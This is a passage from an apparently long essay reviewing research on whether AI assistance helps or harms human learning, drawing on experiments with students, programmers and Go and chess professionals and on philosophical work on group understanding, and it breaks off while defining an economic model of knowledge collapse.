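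A later set of experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing an oracle. Adults worked on fraction problems, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 had been given the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get the right one. After twelve problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the people who had worked alone solved 73% and skipped 11%. Skipping explains only part of the gap, because the AI group got about 71% of the problems they attempted right, compared with about 82% for the others.

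The first comparison was flawed because the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants who worked alone but not weak ones who copied. In a second experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI appeared. The gap was smaller, at 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear. A third experiment, with 168 people and reading-comprehension questions, found a larger gap, at 76% against 89%.

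Each of these experiments lasted about fifteen minutes, too short a time for anyone to forget how to add fractions. The AI users had missed some practice, but they may also have been unwilling to start working hard again, especially as their pay didn't depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that solving it alone feels like more of a chore. If so, the AI users did worse partly because they were less willing to think. That effect might fade after a night's sleep, but nobody retested the participants.

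### Asking for the answer or asking for help

In their second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. Most of them, 61%, said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89%. All these groups had scored about the same on the opening test, but people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so those who didn't use it may have been more motivated.

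Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, observed this in much more detail. They recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI on Trio's main ideas, what a piece of code does, and why a piece of code fails.

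The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The programmers with AI weren't significantly faster, partly because some of them spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on the questions about faulty code. During the tasks, programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and had to work out what had gone wrong.

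From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups.

| What they did with the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find or check for errors, again and again | 4 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
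| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Those two worked almost the same way as the four in the top row, except that they asked follow-up questions. Taking a finished answer may do little harm if a person then asks about it. Typing out the AI's code by hand took longer than pasting it in but seemed no better for learning.

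*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could request simulated AI help. People made more requests when each one cost less, and those who made requests did worse once the help was gone. An oracle's answers would probably be instant and nearly free, so people would be more likely to take them.

### When AI helped, or made no difference

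Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students scored higher on tests after being allowed to use an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchains, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. About half the students were allowed to use AI, and roughly two-thirds of those did. Immediately afterwards, all the students answered five multiple-choice questions without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it earlier averaged 63%, and the others 56%. A week later, on ten new questions, the averages were about 55% and 50%.

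Students who had been allowed to use AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could account for up to a third of their gain on that test. Cheating doesn't obviously explain their lead a week later.

The Middlebury students mostly used AI differently from the Turkish ones. They most often asked it to explain a concept, and they spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Around a third of the AI users had the chatbot do the work for them. Their first essays earned higher marks than those of students without AI, but this advantage disappeared when they wrote another essay alone a week later. The setting also mattered, because students in a laboratory with 35 minutes to fill have little reason to rush, whereas students at home often use AI to finish sooner. For this reason, Contractor and Reyes say their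 result doesn't mean that wider use of AI will raise learning overall.

They also compared their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments. The average gain was 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 57th percentile. Many of those experiments used AI systems designed to teach, or had teachers guiding the students, so the average is weak evidence about chatbots that just give answers. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an earlier experiment with 274 people, compared mathematics help written by ChatGPT with help written by human tutors and with no help. People who had ChatGPT's help gained 17%, while those who had no help gained about 2%.

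Other researchers have found no clear effect. Rojas, in *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, compared two sections of a course over a semester, one of which could use AI. Exam scores hardly differed, although students in the AI section took part more in class. UMass Amherst, where Rojas teaches, notes that everyone sat the exams on paper without AI, and that the AI section met in the afternoon, when students had tended to do slightly worse. But with only 57 students, the study could have detected only a large effect.

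### Reading a summary instead of searching

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) compared learning from AI summaries with learning through a search engine, in seven experiments with 10,462 people. Those who learned from an AI summary reported shallower knowledge. Melumad and Yun argue that this can happen even when the core facts are the same, because people who search have to find the information and put it together themselves.

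Participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found it less helpful, informative and trustworthy when the writer had learned from AI.

This seems to conflict with the gain at Middlebury, where the students without AI also had the web. But the Middlebury students with AI could use both, and many read the sources as well as asking the chatbot about them. They had to write an essay, and correct answers earned them tickets in a prize draw. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that Melumad and Yun's participants earned the same however good their advice was. People with nothing at stake might well read one summary and write three bland sentences, which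 wouldn't show much about what they could have learned from it.

### What the tests asked people to do

"Learning" means something different in each of these experiments. Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is true can explain it in their own words and deal with new cases, but few of the experiments tested both abilities.

| Study | Time before the test | Result without AI | What the test asked for |
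|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | None | 27% after GPT Base, 32% after GPT Tutor, 32% after books only | Solving problems very like the practice ones |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | None | 71% with earlier AI use, 77% without | Solving more fraction problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | None | 50% with earlier AI use, 67% without | Knowing concepts, reading code, finding faults |
| Contractor and Reyes | None, then a week | 63% against 56%, then 55% against 50% | Recalling facts, picking out mechanisms; later an essay |
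| Melumad and Yun | None | Weaker advice after AI summaries | Rating one's own knowledge, writing advice |

The Turkish exam mainly tested whether students could solve problems like the ones they had practiced. Every exam question matched a practice question, so a student who had memorized the method could do well without knowing why it worked. The students with GPT Base did worse even at this, and they probably didn't understand the reasons any better, but the exam can't show how much understanding they lost. It also can't show that the students with GPT Tutor understood as much as those with books.

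The multiple-choice tests at Middlebury are the clearest case of a memory test that people could mistake for a test of understanding. Contractor and Reyes say the tests covered facts and concepts, and some questions asked students to identify a mechanism. But the boy whose house burned down could pick "faulty wiring" from a list of four causes without understanding how it started the fire. The essay a week later is better evidence of understanding, because students had to answer a new question and put the reasons together themselves. Students who had earlier been allowed to use AI wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question, but their gains in accuracy and use of evidence were too uncertain to rely on.

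Shen and Tamkin's questions about faulty code come closest to what Hills has in mind, because a programmer has to work back from the failure to its cause to explain why an unfamiliar program fails. But the programmers without AI had just spent half an hour fixing errors of this kind, so they may have done better partly because they remembered particular mistakes.

It would help if more researchers measured these abilities separately. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), 15 computer science graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. With Copilot they did the work faster and better, but their overall understanding of the program did not improve. They seemed better at finding which part to change but worse at explaining how the program worked and predicting what a change would do. This is what we would expect if AI taught people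 answers without the reasons. With so few students, though, neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

### Why people may not notice

Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam than students with only books, but they didn't think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better.

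People misjudge their understanding in this way even without AI. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, because people who had felt sure about the zipper found they could not say what made the teeth lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People judged their knowledge of facts, such as the capitals of countries, and of film plots much more accurately.

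The difference makes sense because a person who tries to recall the capital of Brazil either gets a name or doesn't, while an explanation has many layers, and people can easily mistake understanding the top one for understanding them all. Rozenblit and Keil also suggested that people confuse what they know with what they can work out when the object is in front of them. Someone holding a zipper can see much of how it works, and may not realize how little of this they know without looking.

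A search engine can have a similar effect. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had just looked up explanations online rated themselves better able to explain *unrelated* things than people who had not. This happened even when the searches failed to find an answer. In 2021 Adrian Ward found that people who had used Google for a general-knowledge quiz expected to know more on a later quiz without it. They seemed to have mistaken some of the information they found through Google for their own knowledge.

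AI systems could make the confusion worse because they answer the exact question with a finished explanation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that fluent answers give people a feeling of knowing without the work of judging. Their paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and it relies on the claim that AI answers are plausible rather than well founded. An oracle's answers would be well founded, but a person could still mistake having read one for being able to produce it. The person would also lose a useful warning, because no answer would ever fail and prompt them to look at it again.

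But the evidence on AI is mixed. Shen and Tamkin's AI users rated their own learning lower than the other programmers did, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Melumad and Yun's participants noticed that their knowledge was shallow. At Middlebury, students allowed to use AI guessed that it had raised their scores by about 4 points, close to the real figure of 5. Students who had not used it guessed that it would have added 25.

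People may notice what they haven't learned more easily than how hard they are working. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), programmers reading code with AI help were about 11% slower to react to a signal, a standard sign of a heavier mental load. They didn't report more effort, and they understood the code no better than without the AI.

Rozenblit and Keil's method is also an easy remedy. A student who closes the chat window and tries to write down why the answer is right will usually find out within a few minutes whether they understand it.

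### Months and years

Most of these tests took place minutes after participants lost access to the AI. Data on longer periods is much more plentiful but less controlled. According to PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores*, David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. Pupils who took up AI scored 18% higher on their homework and finished it in about a third less time, but their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%. TechBriefly's *Students who relied on AI performed worse on later exams* (2026) adds that scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18 to 24% over two years, and that the researchers linked about 80% of the losses to pupils who finished assignments unusually quickly.

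This effect is much larger than most of the experiments found, and it fits the other evidence that copying is the problem. But the pupils chose whether to use AI. A pupil who is losing interest in school may both start copying homework and do worse in exams, so some of the decline attributed to AI might have happened without it.

The results are less bleak for competitive programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked in their practice records for a pattern the researchers associate with AI use. Ordinary users who showed more of this pattern improved more slowly, but users linked to teams for two major international contests did not. The researchers think that contests without AI select for people who use it to add to their practice rather than replace it.

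The AI systems in most of these studies are also old. GPT-4 got half of the Turkish problems wrong, and current models would get nearly all of them right. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a pooled analysis of many studies, found no significant difference between ChatGPT 3.5 and 4, but neither is close to being an oracle. A better system could give better hints to students who want them. It would also make copying more rewarding, and Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from AI agents that do a whole programming task without waiting for questions.

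A lower test score may not matter if people can do without the skill it measures. Shen and Tamkin left questions about writing code out of their quiz, partly because anyone can now ask an AI system to correct a syntax error. A programmer who never learns syntax details may be making a sensible choice, like a person who stops memorizing phone numbers. But students need fractions to follow algebra, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own task. People also need to be able to find faults in code for as long as they have to check what AI systems write.

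With a true oracle, much of that checking would be unnecessary, and fewer skills would be useful enough to keep. The main reason to learn the others would be that understanding is valuable for its own sake.

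## What people learn when a superhuman system is explained to them

Professional Go players have lived with something close to an oracle for about ten years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within two years players could run superhuman programs on their own computers. They still have to choose their own moves in tournaments, so they have a strong reason to learn from the programs and not just look up moves. Researchers can use records of their games to measure how much they learned, and when.

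### Go players before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made between 2014 and 2020. For each move, a program called Leela Zero chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after either one. If the chance is 54% after the program's move and 50% after the player's, the player has lost 4 percentage points. The average loss per move was 3.5 points.

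From March 2016 the players could study AlphaGo's moves, but they could only guess at the plans behind them. In October 2017 Leela Zero came out as an open-source program. For any position, it listed several possible moves, gave a chance of winning for each, and showed how the game would probably continue. The players' losses hardly shrank while they had only AlphaGo's moves to study. After Leela Zero came out, their losses shrank clearly, almost entirely in each player's first 50 moves.

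Shin and colleagues checked whether the players improved because they had access to the new programs or because they had had a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. They looked at men doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little chance to use the programs. After October 2017, the other players showed lasting improvement and these men did not. This is good evidence that the programs helped, although the men in the army also played at most one tournament match a month and so had less practice of every kind.

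The researchers conclude that people learn from an AI system's reasoning and not from its actions alone. But a player who wondered why a move was bad got no stated reason from Leela Zero, only a number and a likely continuation. For the first time, players could also try a stone one point to the left and see how the number changed. Stephen Grimm compared grasping a connection to working a lever, and Leela Zero let players test changes in this way as often as they liked. So the improvement may have come from testing alternatives as much as from seeing the program's reasoning, and the two effects can't be separated using the records.

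Players could also have improved by memorizing the program's usual moves. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, tested this by using another program, KataGo, to rate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The rise remained when the researchers left out the moves that matched KataGo's top-ranked move, about 40% of the total. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50 of each game, by which point nearly every game has diverged from all earlier ones. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from the program's best line, where any memorized sequence would have run out.

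Players also became better at choosing new moves. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence of moves different from that of any earlier game. Before the programs arrived, such a move lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards the difference was about 0.1 points.

*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found the same early-game improvement in 749,190 moves, and players' moves agreed with the program's suggestions more often than before. Some of this may be copying, but a memorized list can't supply good moves in unfamiliar positions, which are the sort of new case Alison Hills has in mind. None of this research tested whether the players could explain their moves. A professional might have gained a better sense of which positions are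 strong without being able to say what makes them strong, and on Hills's account this would be only part of understanding.

### Ideas from inside AlphaZero

Leela Zero left players to work out the general ideas behind its moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such ideas directly from a chess program and teach them to people. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, had learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. When it evaluates a position, its neural network produces thousands of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to some weighted combination of these numbers, and searched for combinations in five steps:

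1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which a stronger and a slightly weaker version of the program preferred different moves. These positions probably call for something the program learned late.
2. In each position, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had also examined. They looked for a combination that scored the preferred continuation at least as high at every step, or at least as low if the idea was to avoid something.
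3. They found other positions in which the same combination separated the preferred continuation from a worse one. These became examples of the idea.
4. They trained an early version of AlphaZero, which usually chose different moves in these positions, on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. They kept ideas that this weaker program could learn, and discarded 97.6% of the candidates.
5. They discarded another 27.1% of what was left, because patterns from human games could account for those ideas about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

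Let *v* be the list of weights, and let *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ be the network's numbers at the same point in the preferred and inferior continuations. The second step is to find a *v* such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each point. Many lists may satisfy this, so the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs. This usually leaves most of the weights at zero, which keeps the idea simple.

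The students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the ideas, but was never told what the ideas were. They then saw AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
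| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). They did better on eight of the thirteen ideas, the same on three and worse on two.

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposes the black king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this idea before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and two of four new ones afterwards.

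The study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and acknowledge that the second set may have been easier, or that the grandmasters may simply have learned to expect strange moves. But they also point out that players at this level always look for surprising moves.

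If the result holds up, the grandmasters learned something from a machine without any verbal explanation. Pessimists about testimony could accept this, since the players saw worked examples and had to find the common idea themselves.

### Giving the reason without the answer

In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested ordinary volunteers rather than world champions, using a simulated AI adviser that, like an oracle, was always right. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Every fact came up three times, with different meals each time. The first question tested who already knew the fact, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested who had learned it.

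The researchers measured learning as the fraction of the possible improvement a person made, so someone who rises from 50% to 75% scores 0.5. In each of three experiments, they compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback given after people answered. One kind was just "Correct" or "Not quite", and the other added a one-sentence explanation.

| Help from the AI | Learning with this help | Learning with the verdict only | Learning with the verdict and explanation |
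|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended answer and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommended answer and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

People made better choices while they had any of the three kinds of AI help, but only the explanation without a recommended answer taught them more than the verdict alone did. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same result. Gajos and Mamykina had expected this because of earlier research on navigation. In one of those studies, people found their way equally well with a map that showed their position and with one that also had arrows showing where to turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows.

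In the middle row of the table, people who tried a problem first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned nothing measurable. This is surprising, because teachers often ask students to try a problem before showing them the solution. People who tried first and then read "Not quite" with the same explanation did learn. Gajos and Mamykina suggest several reasons. People may take less notice of information from an AI system, they may treat a recommendation as optional and feedback as a correction, or they may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer and skipped the explanation. The last reason seems the most likely, since people did learn from the AI's explanations when there was no recommendation to accept.

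These experiments are a limited guide to understanding. A person who learns that avocados are fatty and applies this to another meal has learned a useful fact, but not why avocados are fatty. The final question came within minutes, so the experiments didn't test whether the learning lasted. The versions also differed in more than whether they gave the answer, because on-screen arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only version and to the answer in the others. People who said they enjoy hard thinking learned more from the explanations alone (0.39) than people who enjoy it less (0.26), so withholding the answer may do less for the people who need more help.

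*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), which starts from Gajos and Mamykina's finding, reports that people can become better at deciding for themselves when an explanation addresses the mistake they are likely to make. For example, an explanation that avocados are fatty could begin by acknowledging that people tend to think of them as a light vegetable. This agrees with Federica Malfatti's view that good explainers pay attention to what their listeners already believe.

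A tutor can withhold answers for a whole lesson. The Turkish students whose AI tutor gave only hints learned no more than those with books, but a later trial was more encouraging. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi, randomly assigned 165 pupils in five British secondary schools to different kinds of help by chat. Pupils who had help from LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Tutors particularly praised the model's questions, which they thought made pupils reflect more, and some said they had learned new ways of teaching from it.

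The organizations that built the model and the platform ran this trial and describe it as exploratory. They compared the AI tutor with human tutors, not with a system that gave answers, so the result doesn't show that the questions caused the gain. But pupils had to solve problems on topics that came after the tutoring, which is closer to a test of understanding than repeating the practice problems. Evidence from other subjects is thinner. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which sets out a randomized trial of an AI tutor for British science exams, notes that few researchers have tested such systems under ordinary school conditions.

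### Explanations that only persuade

An explanation can make people more confident in an answer without teaching them anything. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews controlled experiments in which explanations led people to rely more on AI advice but did not help them combine it with their own judgement to make better decisions. Citations can also raise trust, even when the cited source barely supports the claim. According to earlier work that *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) draws on, explanations help only when people can check the answer, and people check only when it takes little effort.

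People may become more suspicious of an AI model without changing how they use it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a system that showed the evidence for each claim in an AI model's answers to questions about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they could see the evidence, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. Some made few changes to its answers because they were short of time. Neither trust nor reliance measures whether a person has understood anything.

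Many AI models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can often read some or all of it. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that this encourages people to defer for bad reasons. Sentences such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" make a system look like a thinker, and so like something that could take over a person's judgement. But the user must also believe that the system knows better, since most of us wouldn't let just anyone calculate a dose of medicine. Lack and colleagues think users believe this because computers have a reputation for precision and people talk of AI surpassing humans. The user then lets the system's reasons replace their own, as Linda Zagzebski thinks people should do with a genuine authority.

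Lack and colleagues make an argument without presenting new data. They acknowledge that visible reasoning doesn't necessarily increase deference, and that the evidence from everyday use is mostly anecdotal. Their best evidence comes from other researchers' medical studies. In one study, explanations sometimes contradicted well-known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In experiments on skin diagnosis by Xu and colleagues, explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI system uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong advice.

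An oracle's diagnosis usually *would* reflect something the doctor didn't know. Deferring to it would rarely lead to a wrong diagnosis, but a doctor who only deferred would miss a good chance to learn. If the oracle's explanation contradicted her beliefs, one of those beliefs would probably be wrong, and she could ask the oracle which.

Lack and colleagues also object that a chain of reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. This matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a system, but less to someone who already has good reason to trust it and wants to understand the subject. The drawing with L-shapes explains why odd numbers add up to squares, even if an oracle found the formula in an entirely different way. The learner only needs the explanation to be true of the odd numbers. So the paper's advice not to ask models for reasons for their answers seems too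 strong. It would reduce misplaced trust, but it would also take away explanations that people could learn from.

### Needing the explanation

The experiments suggest that an explanation is more likely to teach people something if they can't finish the task without reading it. Many of the people who saw a recommended meal probably didn't read the explanation carefully because they didn't need it, while those who had only the sentence about avocados had to use it to choose. Asking people to attempt a problem first isn't enough if they can then replace their answer with a better one and move on.

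An oracle always has the finished answer, so it would have to hold it back or give the user something else to do with the explanation. After telling the boy that faulty wiring burned down his house, it could ask whether the fire would have started with the power switched off. He can't answer that by repeating the explanation. If he says yes, he doesn't connect the wiring with electricity, and the oracle can explain that next. Asking him to put the explanation in his own words would probably help for the same reason, although these experiments didn't test that separately.

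The user could also ask for such questions, or make a prediction before reading on. Go players did something similar when they thought of a move and then compared it with Leela Zero's. Nobody made them do this, but they knew they would soon have to play without the program, an incentive that someone who can always ask an oracle doesn't have.

### Ideas that people can take in

Even an eager student can learn only ideas that a human mind can grasp. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's processing looks less like human chess thinking in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. The researchers could detect the human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only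 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

People can still learn some ideas that human chess games explain poorly. Schut and colleagues deliberately chose such ideas from AlphaZero's late layers, and the grandmasters got better at most of them. But the researchers had picked these ideas partly because another program could learn them from examples, and they rejected far more candidates than they kept. Many of the rejected ideas may have been too specific to a single position to be worth teaching. Others may have been valuable but hard to learn, and the experiment can't show how many.

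The researchers also found it hard to describe the ideas in words without oversimplifying them, so it may be too strict to require that an idea fit existing human concepts. The grandmasters only needed to recognize what several examples had in common, and a new word could come later. The word would still be useful, because a player who can find the right move but can't say what it has in common with the other examples will struggle to justify or teach it.

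Sometimes there may be no general idea to learn. Korean professionals didn't improve in the middle of the game (roughly each player's 51st to 140th moves), even with Leela Zero to help them. Shin and colleagues suggest that these positions are too complicated and vary too much between games. If the best move depends on the exact arrangement of a hundred stones, a player can see that it is best and follow the whole continuation, but may learn nothing useful for the next game. It isn't yet clear whether the hard part of the Riemann proof is more like these positions or the bishop's detour.

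A student also needs the right prior knowledge. The bishop's detour makes sense to a grandmaster who knows why an exposed king is dangerous and what a queen is normally worth. A beginner who saw the same moves would learn only that AlphaZero gave up its queen. Schut and colleagues chose elite players because they suspected nobody else could learn these ideas from examples alone, and they think other players might need a different kind of teaching. For most people, an oracle would have to start by teaching ordinary human chess.

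## What a whole population loses when it defers

People already defer on nearly everything, so a population with an AI oracle might only be doing more of the same. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because its carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine checking any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to check them all. He also accepts the theory of relativity, though he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he could never follow the evidence for the theory. He concludes that people who insisted on thinking everything out for themselves would hold cruder and less rational beliefs.

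Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics article about short-lived "charmed" particles, which had 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the article came from. None of them could have revised the theory in light of the results, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

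In cases like this, nobody has all the evidence for the conclusion. Hardwig thinks we must either accept that a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or say that the *group* knows it although no single member does.

But Hardwig also says that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the necessary evidence. Whichever part of the physics experiment a critic asked about, someone on the team could explain it. If the chain ends with an oracle, the evidence may be just as good, but there may be nobody who can explain it. On the day the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, nobody could explain why its hardest step worked, even though anyone could find out that the proof was correct.

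A community can therefore still know things through an oracle, but it is less clear that it understands them. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) uses two accounts of group understanding from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd. On the deflationary account, a group understands something only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary account, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on its members' understanding. The inflationary account fits the physics team better, since the deflationary account implies that humanity has never understood particle physics.

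DuVall argues that a language model can't contribute to a group's understanding on either account, because it grasps nothing itself and can't recognize that it depends on others. This may not be true of every future system. But even if an oracle could count as a member of a group, the people in the group would still be missing something if only the oracle understood. They would be like the family whose house burned down if only the fire chief knew how wiring starts fires.

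### Few people, nobody yet, or nobody ever again

We should measure the loss against what people would have understood without the oracle. If the oracle discovers something that no human would ever have found, and nobody understands the discovery, people haven't lost any understanding.

Suppose that without an oracle, 2,000 people in a country of a million would understand why a certain drug works. How much the country loses by deferring to an oracle depends on how many people still understand it, and on whose understanding matters.

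| With the oracle | If understanding is good for each person who has it | If it is enough that the community has it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people understand it | 1,950 people miss out | No loss, as long as some of the 50 remain |
| Nobody does, but someone could learn it | 2,000 people miss out | A complete loss until someone learns it |
| Nobody does, and nobody could learn it any more | 2,000 people miss out, and so do later generations | A complete and permanent loss |

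If understanding is good for each person who has it, nearly all the loss happens as the number of people who understand falls from 2,000 to 50, and the last 50 account for only 2.5% of it. If the community only needs some of its members to understand, that fall does no harm, but the last few people matter enormously.

Neither view seems right alone. One hermit who understood all of science would satisfy the community view, even if everybody else only looked things up. On the individual view, the last specialist in a field matters no more than the two-thousandth, although only the last one's death leaves nobody to teach the subject. The 1,950 people may also have spent their time learning to understand something else instead.

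When nobody understands something but someone could learn it, the length of the delay matters most. Suppose mathematicians without AI would have proved a theorem in 2060 and understood it at once. If a machine proves it in 2026 and they need ten years to understand the proof, they understand it in 2036, 24 years earlier than they would have without AI. If they never study the proof because they already have the result, they lose the understanding they would have had from 2060 onwards.

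A loss is permanent only if nobody can recover what was lost, as when the last speaker of a language dies before anyone has recorded it. An oracle that can teach makes such losses much less likely, since it could still explain the drug after every pharmacologist had retired. But someone would first have to be willing to learn the chemistry, perhaps for years, with no older colleague to show that it was worth the trouble.

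The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined scientists in this position in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a one-page story in *Nature*. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, now do all the important science and share it through a neural link that ordinary brains can't use. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Some human scientists have given up, and the rest interpret the metahumans' work by deciphering their old papers, taking their devices apart, and pointing detectors at their laboratories to guess what is happening inside.

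The editorial defends this work because interpreting adds to what humans know, as original research did, and because humans may spot uses that metahumans overlook, such as a treatment that would let ordinary adults gradually become as intelligent as metahumans. The interpreters also make some progress, and recent experiments have confirmed one reading of a set of ten-year-old papers. Chiang's scientists have lost the chance to discover things first, but they may well understand more about nature than they would have in a world without metahumans. Their worst problem is that nobody explains anything to them. An oracle could answer their questions and explain again when they were stuck.

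### How a community could stop learning

A community could lose its experts even if nobody wanted that to happen. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) uses an economic model to show how. When a doctor works through a difficult case, she finds out what is wrong with her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge of the disease. She does the work mainly for the patient, so if an AI system tells her what is wrong, she has less reason to do it, and the case no longer adds to medical knowledge.

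The main quantities in the model are:

- *X*, the community's stock of general knowledge, such as how diseases work. It measures how precise people's best guess about the general state of the world is, and equals one divided by the variance of that guess;
- *E*, the total effort that people in the community put into learning;
- λ, the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort produces;
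- Σ², the amount by which the world changes in each generation, which makes old knowledge out of date;
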